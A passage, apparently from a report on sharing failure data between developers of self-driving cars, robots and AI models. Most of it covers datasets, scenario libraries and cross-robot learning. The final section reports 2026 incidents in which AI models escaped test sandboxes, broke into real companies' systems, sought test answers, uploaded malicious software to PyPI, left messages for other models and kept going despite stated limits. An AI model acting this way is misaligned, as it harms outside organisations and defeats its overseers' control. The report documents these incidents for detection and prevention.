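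The third row is more worrying because both remedies together recovered about 3 of the 18 points lost. The sparser lidar is the most obvious explanation, but the cities also differ, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A company in this position would do much better to label its own recordings.

Camera data is no easier to reuse. *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023) found that moving the cameras sharply reduced the accuracy of models that map the area around a car. Re-rendering the training images as if they had been taken from the new position recovered an average of 14.7% of the lost accuracy. Newer models may cope better with all of these changes, but these experiments used ordinary traffic with thousands of labeled cars, which is far more data to adapt with than a developer gets from borrowing forty recordings of closed lanes.

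Planners that work from a map and a list of objects avoid most of this. For example, the policy described earlier that was trained only on US maps drove about as realistically in Singapore as one trained there. For such a planner, another company's failures keep most of their value once someone has turned them into scenarios.

### Scenario libraries

A scenario library stores reconstructed situations in a common format so any developer can run them. The standards body ASAM maintains two widely used formats, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for how traffic moves on it. *CommonRoad* (2017), from the Technical University of Munich, separates the situation from the vehicle and the scoring rule, so a user can run the same situation with a truck instead of a car. Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI opened in 2021, started with about 250,000 scenarios.

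A dataset can contain many driving scenarios but few failures. Sandhaus and colleagues cite recent reviews which found that the datasets companies share consist mostly of everyday driving. They also cite a test in which object detectors trained on standard driving data scored only 12.8% for average recall (roughly, the share of objects a model finds) on unusual road objects. That result led to CODA, a public dataset of such cases.

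The evidence that scenario libraries make cars safer is indirect. Researchers have generated dangerous situations in simulation, retrained driving models on them, and seen the models improve, usually in the same kind of simulation. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that a company's cars failed less on real roads after it adopted someone else's scenarios. A buyer should ask for that comparison. If it isn't available, the buyer should run a few hundred of the scenarios and count how many expose a fault its engineers agree is real. If none do, more scenarios from the same library probably won't help.

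### The case for compulsory detail

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring companies that test on public roads to share detailed safety data through a trusted body, with more data for every disengagement, near-crash and crash. In principle, a rival could then reconstruct the event instead of reading a one-line summary.

Goedicke and colleagues make a mainly ethical argument. Testing on public roads is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part, and medical research has rules for that situation, including keeping risks as low as possible. Several companies are running much the same experiment on the same streets, so if one discovers a dangerous situation and keeps it secret, the others expose the public to it again. Goedicke and colleagues compare this with medical devices, where US manufacturers must report deaths and serious malfunctions to a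 database that competitors can read.

"Dangerous road situations are dangerous regardless of which particular AV encounters them", they write. That is true of one of their examples, in which a Google test car encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom in the street, but not of Pony.ai's rounding error. A sharing rule based on this argument would help most with failures that start outside the car, and it would need a separate field for causes inside it.

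The proposal must also define "detailed". Goedicke and colleagues distinguish sensor data from modeled data, such as the objects a car detected and the paths it predicted for them. Modeled data is compact and easier for another company's simulator to read. But companies process the same kind of sensor data differently, and modeled data contains the first car's mistakes. To study a perception failure, a rival therefore needs at least some of the raw sensor data. Companies are less willing to share raw data than modeled data, because many of their engineers regard it as a competitive advantage.

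### What another operator could take from Waymo's freeway failures

Waymo's construction-zone filings contain almost no data, but a rival could still use them. The first version, which reached NHTSA on June 17, describes the remedy in a single sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version, sent on July 2, is far more useful because it lists what the new software does: it recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, slows down when the car may be inside one, and responds better there to emergency vehicles. Another operator could turn each of these improvements into a test for its own cars without knowing how Waymo achieved it.

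| What Waymo disclosed | What another operator could do with it | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed ramp closure signs and drove between cones | Search its own logs and build tests | The roads |
| Better handling of planned closures, and more powers for remote staff | Copy the procedures | Very little |
| The software may have ranked another hazard above the closure | Check how its own planner ranks the two | A planner that makes a similar trade-off |
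| The software may not have recognised the zone | Test recognition with its own sensors | Sensors and training data, before it can assume the same weakness |
| The June software update | Nothing directly | The software itself |

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Any operator, whatever sensors its cars use, could close a stretch of road to its whole fleet as soon as one car has trouble there.

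Every affected Waymo car had the new software by June 29, but cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn, so a second operator would have been wrong to assume that the July remedy had solved the problem. The autumn events are more useful to that operator than the spring ones because they are cases a car can still get wrong after engineers have worked on the problem.

Other failures that came to light in November suggest a wider set of tests. KQED reports that a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the two recalls that Waymo then issued at once. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other was for manual traffic control, after cars had failed to stay stopped for police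 hand signals. According to Rivers, the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

Cones, closure signs, patrol cars and an officer's raised hand all temporarily override the painted lanes and the map. Waymo hasn't said that its failures share a cause, and they may not. But an operator preparing for the same freeways could base its tests on what these signals have in common, putting a police car where the May recordings had cones, to find out whether its own cars obey one kind of temporary instruction and ignore another.

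## Reusing one robot's demonstrations and failures on another robot

A driving planner that works from a map and a list of objects can largely ignore which vehicle recorded a scene. A robot arm's recording is harder to separate from the arm, because it consists of that arm's camera views, joint positions and gripper commands. Most experiments on sharing these recordings use demonstrations, which are successful runs, usually with a person steering the robot. Failed runs contain the same signals, so a robot that can't learn from another robot's successes is unlikely to learn much from the raw records of that robot's failures. Only a few studies have tested shared data in which many of the runs went badly.

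### Fitting many bodies into one policy

Behaviour cloning, the usual training method, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation. To train one policy on data from several kinds of robot, developers must first put every robot's observations and actions into a common format. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) did this for 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, which together held over a million runs by 22 kinds of robot.

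The researchers chose one camera view from each dataset, resized the images, and converted each robot's actions to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far it was open. The policy takes recent images and a written instruction and outputs those seven numbers, which each robot then rescales for its own use.

The alignment was only rough. The cameras were in different places, and the numbers meant a position in some datasets and a speed in others, so the same seven numbers could move two robots quite differently.

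The researchers trained two networks on data from nine kinds of arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters. RT-2-X has 55 billion and started from a model that had already learned from images and text on the web. (Robotics researchers call this second kind a vision-language-action model.) In five laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method four times, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where data was plentiful, pooling helped much less:

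| Robot and place of test | Small network, that robot's data only | Small network, pooled data | Large network, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Training on pooled data lowered the small network's score on Google's robot by 19 points, and the large network only matched a network trained on that robot's data alone. The large network did best at Stanford, but it had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the small one, so the pooled data may not be the reason.

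A better-controlled test looked at skills that appeared in the WidowX data but not in the Google robot's. A 55-billion-parameter model trained only on the Google robot's runs succeeded at 27% of these tasks. Training on the pooled data raised this to 76%, and removing the main WidowX dataset from the pool lowered it to 43%. So even a robot with plenty of data can benefit from a different robot's data if its own lacks the skill. O'Neill and colleagues did not test any robot that was absent from the training data.

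### Human hands, another arm, or the robot itself

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as another type of robot. Volunteers did household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists, and software converted their hand movements into the format of a robot's gripper movements. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on equal parts human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. They couldn't reliably estimate how far a hand was open, so the model learned when to grip from robot data alone.

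In each test, only the human recordings showed the new home, objects or task. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and success at tidying a dresser rose from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects on it rose from 53% to 63%. Robots had packed eggs into cartons but had never sorted them by colour, and sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. The human recordings totalled about 14 hours.

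For the table-clearing task, the researchers also collected 400 demonstrations on a UR5, an industrial arm, and used them to train a different arm made by ARX. The UR5 data and the human data both improved the policy, but less than recordings from the ARX arm itself did. In the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as data from the target robot.

These gains depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. At 0% and 25%, human recordings didn't help. On the dresser task, they brought no gain up to 50% and may have done some harm. Clear gains appeared at 75% and grew when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot. The model's internal representations of human and robot recordings were quite separate at first, but began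 to overlap as pretraining became more varied. Borrowed recordings that are valuable to a company starting from a broadly trained model could therefore be worthless to one training from scratch.

### Variety for the cameras, matched runs for the gripper

The choice of runs matters when a recipient can get only a limited amount of borrowed data. Yang, Finn and Sadigh studied this choice in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), for a recipient with 50 demonstrations of its own. They separated three differences between robots: camera viewpoint, the shape of the gripper and arm, and the appearance of the robot and scene.

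For each difference, they varied the borrowed data in two ways while keeping its quantity fixed. The data either covered a broad range of conditions or focused on the recipient's conditions. It also had one of three degrees of pairing: unrelated runs, runs of the same task with the same objects and starting positions, or runs that also followed the same path. They found runs of the last kind using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two recordings in time so that corresponding moments line up.

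In simulated kitchens, adding more camera positions and scenes helped policies handle differences in viewpoint and appearance, raising success by an average of 17%. Adding more kinds of gripper and arm raised success only from 42% to 44%, while using paired runs raised it to between 62% and 64%. Paired data outperformed unpaired data by an average of 23 points. Apparently, a policy can learn to ignore camera angle by seeing many angles, but seeing many grippers doesn't teach it how one gripper's movements correspond to another's.

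Yang and colleagues then replaced 40% of the Open X-Embodiment data with matched runs. Success rose by an average of 19% in simulation and 22.5% on real robots. In another test on real robots, policies trained on the public WidowX dataset alone never succeeded on a different arm. With matched runs added, they put a strawberry in a pot up to 75% of the time and stacked a block up to 65% of the time. On a different table, the best results fell to 50% and 40%. All the real-world tests took place in two buildings and used one base model.

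The study used no failed runs, but it suggests a sensible way to use them. When a contributor's robot drops a cup, the recipient could put the same kind of cup in the same position and have its own robot attempt the task. This would produce a matched pair and immediately show whether the recipient's robot has the same problem. The contributor would need to supply a photograph of the scene and the objects' positions, which a log of joint angles doesn't contain.

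### The same arm, built two years apart

Demonstrations can fail to transfer even between two arms of the same model. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024, that ran the same controller software. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations from one arm moved a box onto a desk 98% of the time on that arm and 18% on the other.

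Most logs store the commands sent to the arm, but an arm rarely moves exactly as commanded. If one arm covers only 90% of each commanded distance, the person steering it has to command 33.3 centimetres to move the gripper 30. A second arm that covers 99% would move 33 centimetres on the same commands and overshoot the cup by 3.

Lee and colleagues instead trained the policy on how far the gripper actually moved at each step. A small formula then converts the desired movement into a command for the recipient's arm:

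command = W × desired movement + b

The software finds W and b by comparing commands with results while the arm moves randomly for about a minute. It keeps adjusting W and b during the task. The success rate on the second arm was 84% with this method.

The method also worked between different models of arm. A Franka swept a cloth across a table in 92% of trials after training on 250 demonstrations from a UR5 and none from a Franka. A policy trained on the UR5's commands failed every time. On three other tasks, with 20 Franka demonstrations added, the method beat training on commands by an average of 30%. Replaying the UR5's commands on the Franka made the gripper stray from its path by an average of 12 to 17 centimetres, depending on the task. Replaying the converted movements reduced this to 2 centimetres or less.

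A contributor should therefore log both what the software commanded and where the gripper went. Without both, a recipient can't tell whether the policy chose the wrong movement or the arm failed to carry out the right one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the log may still omit force, which matters because two grippers can close by the same distance and squeeze a cup very differently.

### Sixteen bodies and a lot of bad walking

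Behaviour cloning copies whatever is in the data, so a policy cloned from runs in which a robot drops cups learns to drop cups. Reinforcement learning can use bad runs because every step comes with a reward, a score for how well it went. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from stored runs.

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, tested what happens when robots with many different bodies share such data. They mainly used implicit Q-learning, which estimates each recorded action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than a typical action in the same situation. The method then weights each action by exp(β × advantage) when training the policy. If β is 1, an action one point better than typical gets a weight of about 2.7, and an action one point worse gets a weight of 0.37.

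Nine of the 16 simulated robots had four legs, six had two, and one had six. Each learned to walk by trial and error while the researchers saved its attempts. For each robot, they assembled several datasets of a million time steps. The expert dataset came entirely from the fully trained robot. In the "70% suboptimal" dataset, 700,000 time steps came from the early, clumsy part of training and 300,000 from the late part. The researchers trained one policy on data from all 16 robots, using a network that can handle different numbers of joints and feet, and compared it with 16 policies each trained on one robot's data.

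With expert data, sharing did no harm. The average reward was 63.30 for the separate policies and 63.35 for the shared one, and no robot lost as much as one point. With the suboptimal data, the results varied enormously:

| Robot | Body | Reward when trained alone | Reward when trained with the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Four legs | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | Four legs | 16.0 | 40.5 |
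| ANYmal B | Four legs | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 | Humanoid | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| NAO | Small humanoid | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Cassie | Two legs, no torso | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average of all 16 | | 39.4 | 37.6 |

This pool's average fell by less than two points, which obscured the collapse of two humanoids. Both had learned to walk well from their own suboptimal data. The damage occurred only when the robots shared bad runs.

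This is negative transfer, as in the pooled failure-rate estimate earlier, but the mechanism is different. During training, each robot's data produces a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the shared network. Opposing gradients cancel. If the gradients from nine four-legged robots each push a parameter up by 1 and a humanoid's gradient pushes it down by 4, the parameter goes up by 5. Abe and colleagues found that conflicts between pairs of robots became more common as the share of suboptimal data rose and as they added more varied bodies. Robots with similar bodies tended to have better-aligned gradients, and the dataset had plenty of four-legged robots but few robots resembling the H1 or G1.

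That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported correlation suggests. Abe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.815 between how well a robot's gradients agreed with the others' and how much it gained from sharing, but they included only the six robots whose reward changed by more than 10 points. For all 16 robots, their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.28. A shortage of similar bodies also doesn't explain why the two smallest humanoids, NAO and Robotis OP3, lost only four or five points.

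### Grouping robots by body

As a remedy, Abe and colleagues tested updating the policy for one group of similar robots at a time. They represented each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, including their positions and control settings, and grouped the robots by the distances between their graphs. On the suboptimal data, grouping raised the average reward from 36.6 to 51.2 for walking forwards and from 38.7 to 49.6 for walking backwards. It made almost no difference on expert data.

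In a separate comparison on the forward data, random groups improved the result by 3% and the measured groups improved it by 38%. Common-sense groups (four-legged, six-legged and two kinds of two-legged robot) made it 8% worse. Leg count evidently misses differences that affect the network, such as limb length and motor placement.

Some of the improvement came from extra training, because grouping gives the policy one update per group. When the researchers gave the ungrouped method the same number of updates, its reward rose from 37.6 to 44.2, compared with 52.0 for the grouped method. Grouping itself therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain.

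A pool could adopt this idea with little effort, because the groups depend only on descriptions of the robots' bodies. The organisers could work them out before any contributor shared a run. A recipient with an unusual robot could instead use the pool only as a starting point. When Abe and colleagues trained on 15 robots and then fine-tuned on data from the one they had left out, that robot learned faster than it did from scratch. They show this for three robots, including the G1.

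These experiments all involved walking in simulation. The suboptimal steps came from robots that were still learning, whereas a failure record usually comes from a trained robot that went wrong in service. Such a record also lacks a reward for each step, so the recipient would have to work out where the run went wrong and score each step.

### Detectors and explainers

A developer can also use failures to train a second model that monitors the policy, without changing the policy itself. This monitor, the robotics equivalent of a safeguard classifier, either raises an alarm or explains what went wrong so that the robot can try again.

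Real failures are slow to collect, so researchers often create them artificially. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) took successful simulated runs and inserted seven kinds of fault, such as a gripper that doesn't close, a grip that loosens while the robot is moving, or steps in the wrong order. They used the resulting 49,000 images, paired with questions and answers, to train a 13-billion-parameter model to judge whether a step had succeeded and explain any failure.

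In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 9,440 failed robot runs with six kinds of fault. All but 480 of the runs were simulated, and the researchers trained their model only on simulated ones. The model takes a video of a run as input and can suggest a correction, such as moving the gripper to the left.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on a robot policy's successful and failed runs. The detector uses the numbers in the policy's final layer to score how likely a run is to fail. Its developers noticed that when a policy was failing, these numbers drifted into the same region whatever the task was.

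| System | Source of its training failures | Test on another robot or policy |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | Faults inserted into simulated runs | Yes, on recordings of a real UR5 arm's failures |
| RoboFAC | Faults inserted into simulated runs | Yes, on a real SO-100 arm, including one running a policy that played no part in the training data |
| SAFE | The monitored policy's own runs | No, only on new tasks |

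AHA judged success or failure correctly 70% of the time on new tasks in the same simulator and 64% of the time on the real UR5. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 57% on the UR5 after seeing five examples. AHA also scored 100% in a second simulator, but that test had only 130 examples, with faults created by the same software. Duan and colleagues therefore show that manufactured failures can teach a model something about a real robot it has never seen, but a model that misjudges about a third of real runs isn't ready to supervise them.

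RoboFAC also lost some accuracy on real robots. It averaged between 82 and 85 on different kinds of simulated task and 69 on real ones, where GPT-4o scored 66. On the real videos, the general models were slightly better at detecting failures, while RoboFAC was better at suggesting corrections. A recipient could sensibly use a general model to detect failures and train another model on shared failure data to suggest corrections.

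Ye and colleagues then had the model advise a real arm on four tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The arm succeeded in 47.5% of trials without advice, 56.25% with advice from GPT-4o, and 61.25% with advice from RoboFAC. These rates are consistent with 20 trials per task, in which case RoboFAC's lead over GPT-4o would be four trials out of 80 and could easily be luck. The improvement over no advice is more convincing, though still modest.

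SAFE's detector was fairly good on new tasks. In simulation, its two versions gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 77% and 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. But its developers trained it separately for each policy, and they say it's unclear whether it would work on robots with different bodies. Attacks on one language model's representations mostly failed on independently developed models, and a detector that reads one policy's internal representations would probably transfer poorly to another policy too. Two companies that fine-tune the same published robot model might be able to share such a detector, but nobody tested that in these studies.

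The alarm threshold has a similar limitation, so a recipient would have to set it again from its own successful runs. The developers set it from successful runs so that no more than a chosen share of future successes should cause a false alarm. This guarantee depends on future runs resembling the earlier ones, which they won't if the robot changes.

Pooling the training data for these systems would also require reconciling their failure labels. The number of failure types ranges from two to eleven across the five robot-failure datasets that Ye and colleagues compare. A contributor's "slip" may be part of a recipient's "grasping error", so it is safer to share the recording and a plain description along with the label.

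### Perception, planning and contact

The cause of a failed run is often unclear. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may not have suited the cup, or the arm may have moved too late. The cause affects what another robot can learn from the run.

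Perception failures have a good chance of transferring. The demonstration studies show that training on more viewpoints, scenes and objects helps a different robot, and recordings of a glass cup that one robot couldn't see against a window would add similar variety. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies added real perception failures to the training data. AHA and RoboFAC have no category for perception failures. Their fault types describe what the arm did wrong, such as picking up the wrong object, but don't specify whether the robot misread the scene or the instruction.

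A planning failure, such as trying to put a cup in a drawer before opening it, barely depends on the robot's body. Kareer and colleagues' egg-sorting test shows that knowledge about a task can transfer from human hands to a robot. Duan and colleagues also connected AHA to a planning program so that the program could use AHA's explanations of failures to revise its plan. Across three tasks, with ten trials each, the program's success rate was 36.7% higher with AHA's explanations than with GPT-4o's.

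However, planning failures may be rare in a robot that has already learned its task. In Ye and colleagues' real-world test, advice about which steps to take raised the arm's success rate to 50%, the same as advice from a model that wasn't trained on failures. The 61.25% success rate came from advice about how to move the gripper. The researchers concluded that most of the arm's failures happened during execution.

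The evidence is thinnest for contact failures, where the robot touches the object and something slips, jams or breaks. These failures are hard to share because, for example, friction differs between grippers. A two-fingered gripper holds a cup if twice the squeezing force times the coefficient of friction is at least the cup's weight. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons, so a gripper with rubber fingertips and a coefficient of 0.8 can hold it with a squeeze of 2 newtons. A gripper with smooth plastic fingertips and a coefficient of 0.2 would drop the cup at that force. It needs 7.4 newtons, which might crush a paper cup.

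A contributor's record of a slip would therefore give the recipient the wrong force even if every movement were right. The simulated slips in AHA don't help with this, because the software loosens the grip at a set time. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that matched runs on both grippers would offer the best chance of making such records useful, but no study here tested whether records of one gripper's slips help another gripper avoid dropping objects.

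### Better task success is not fewer injuries

The robot experiments above measured completed tasks, rewards for walking, or correct judgements about videos, and none measured injuries, how hard a robot hit anything, or how close it came to a person. Gao and colleagues treat safety as a separate measure from robustness, which is whether the robot still completes its task when conditions change.

Task success and safety can move in opposite directions. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 runs and hits someone's hand in one of them. After training on another robot's data, it fails in 20 of 100 runs, but it moves faster and hits a hand in two. Task success has risen from 60% to 80%, while the number of injuries has doubled. If the robot gets five attempts at each task, the success rate can also hide up to four failed attempts before a success, each of which could have hurt someone.

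Some methods that raise success rates could be dangerous near people. Lee and colleagues increased the weight of the box from 90 to 530 grams. The policy trained on commands never lifted it, while their method succeeded 92% of the time because it increased the commands when the arm moved less than expected. If a person were blocking the arm, the same adjustment would make it push harder against them. A recipient would need a separate limit on force, which the robot can't learn from the borrowed data because the recordings don't include force.

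A failure detector doesn't fill the gap either. RoboFAC took 6.7 seconds on average to return advice, far too long to prevent a collision. SAFE's detector adds less than a thousandth of a second, but it was trained on runs labeled by whether the robot finished its task. A run in which the robot grazed someone's hand before putting the knife in the rack would therefore count as a success.

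## Acting on another developer's incident report

An incident report can make another developer's system safer by giving that developer a reason to search for the same failure, or by providing material for a test. Both happened in 2026, after AI models from four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Incident reports are almost useless as training data, however, because they are mostly prose.

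### One disclosure, then three more

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case to become public. OpenAI was running models through a difficult test called ExploitGym in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The models escaped through previously unknown flaws in a software service inside the sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and the next day investigators there connected it to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

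On July 23 Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found signs of internet access the same day and stopped all such tests. By July 24 it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the test environments.

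Meta's case became public on August 5. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's case followed on September 18. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran.

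| Company | When its models broke in | What led to the discovery | Supplier of the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Its own security alert | OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic | January, and from April on | OpenAI's disclosure | Irregular |
| Meta | Before August 5 | Probably a warning from Irregular | Irregular |
| Google | May | Probably a warning from Irregular | Irregular |

The Straits Times also lists OpenAI among the companies whose incidents were linked to Irregular. OpenAI's account doesn't support this, because it describes an internal test on OpenAI's own infrastructure and never mentions Irregular.

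### A reason to look, then a shared supplier

OpenAI's first disclosure gave other developers very little information they could act on. Three days later, AI executives were still demanding to know how the intrusion had happened (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report on August 26, more than a month after Anthropic found its three incidents.

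The only fact Anthropic needed from OpenAI was that models in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet. Evidence of Anthropic's own failures had been in its files since April, but nobody was likely to find it by accident. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched, so someone reading runs at random would have had to read about 16,000 to have an even chance of finding one.

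The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic searched for the outcome, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed. If it had looked only for the software flaws that OpenAI's models exploited, it would probably have found nothing. A developer that knows little about the cause of another's incident should also search for the outcome.

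Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27. An Irregular spokesperson later said that Google's incident involved the same issue that had affected other labs, and that all the relevant labs had heard about it by the end of July. Judging by the dates, the warning probably passed from Anthropic through Irregular to Meta and Google within days, though either company may have found its own case first.

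This is the clearest example of a shared cause among the incidents. Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark come from different companies with different training data and safety training, but those differences had no effect on whether the connection was open. Irregular could fix its environments for every customer at once, and says it has. The organisations that the models broke into also benefited. Neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

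Google's case stayed out of the news for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Google confirmed the case after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The delay probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, since they already knew about the fault. It was worse for developers that used other testing companies, because a fourth case would have given them another reason to check their own environments.

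### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

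The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, which made that belief a poor guide to where to look. It would have been safer to search every run for signs of a connection, including runs in environments everyone considered sealed.

Anthropic's second search was much closer to this. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

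Finding all four known incidents was a useful but weak check. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch four out of four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the second search also knew what the four looked like, so the search may be worse at finding incidents of a different kind. A developer can better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by having people who aren't involved in it write a few dozen artificial incidents, hiding these in its logs, and counting how many the search finds.

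The missed incident was the earliest of those reported. If Anthropic had found it in January and told Irregular, they might have closed the connection before Google's test in May.

OpenAI also had early evidence that it did not use. In late May, an internal team saw a model leaving messages for other models in a shared software service and getting internet access that it shouldn't have had. The people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realise that the messages and the internet access were important. They blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed. By July 8 the models had a new message board. Even a developer with no partners can therefore gain from sharing failure data between its own teams, if one team has seen something that another needs to know.

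### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so by this account they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. About six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It still blamed the misconfiguration for the internet access, but it now also found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

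The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% that way during the incident.

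Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from that point, a method called resampling. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 stopped pursuing the original upload only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of reruns.

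Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the system, from 69% of reruns to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that engagement was harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

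Some of the more reassuring statements in the July report also looked weaker after further tests:

| Anthropic's account in July | What it found later |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents, involving six runs. | There were four, involving seven runs. |
| The models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. | Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real. |
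| The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. |
| Clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. | A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. |

The July claim could still be true despite the last row, because Anthropic inserted its reminders when the model was already close to doing harm, and limits in the original prompt might have kept the model from starting. But the runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, so a developer that adds a sentence to its prompt should check whether the model still follows that sentence late in a run.

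The third row is also relevant to Google's case. Google's vice-president of security engineering said that Gemini stopped in all three instances when it realised that it had accessed real companies. Anthropic had said much the same about its newest model before resampling suggested that the model may have stopped by luck. Google could resample Gemini's transcripts to test its own claim.

A developer reading the July report could have relied on its account of the open connection, which held up. Its explanation of why the models behaved as they did was much less reliable. Checking network access and searching logs take little effort and are worth doing even if that explanation is wrong, but changes to training take a lot of effort and depend on it being right. Someone who accepted the July explanation might have fixed the network and left the model alone, which would have been little protection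 against a model like OpenAI's that could break out of a working sandbox.

The September diagnosis may change too. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and their attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak support. They also found no single cause for the biased reasoning.

### Impossible tasks with no way to stop

In both companies' later reports, many of the models were working on tasks they could not complete, a less obvious cause the incidents share.

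Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board during the incident. At Anthropic, the internal research model's target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model went looking for it. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

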